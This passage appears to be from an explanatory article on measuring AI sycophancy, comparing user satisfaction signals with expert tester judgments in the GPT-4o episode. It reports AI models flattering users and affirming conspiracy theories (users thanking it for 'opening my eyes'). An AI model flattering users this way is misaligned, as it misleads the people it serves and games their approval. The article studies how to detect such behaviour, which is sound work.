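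A study of ChatGPT use quoted by National Review found that messages asking for information or advice scored higher than other messages on both inferred satisfaction and direct feedback. The agreement eases concern about classification errors, but flattery would raise both scores if users enjoy it. *WildFeedback* counts thanks and praise as signs of satisfaction, and some of the Claude users who had adopted conspiracy theories thanked the AI with remarks such as "you've opened my eyes".

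### Expert review

Expert testers have one advantage over users because the flattery isn't about them. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that its prepared tests and A/B test had both missed. OpenAI has since promised to give such judgments more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

But these testers were a small group of insiders, whom OpenAI describes as experienced model designers familiar with its written rules for model behavior. They may dislike a tone that most users find pleasant, and they don't bring personal problems to the model as many users do. Testers who spend an afternoon with a model could also miss effects that build up over weeks of conversation.

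The episode is also a single case, and people remember it because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and it hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about an update that then caused no trouble. If they have doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one were weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI could check this by recording each tester's verdict before every launch and comparing it with later complaints.
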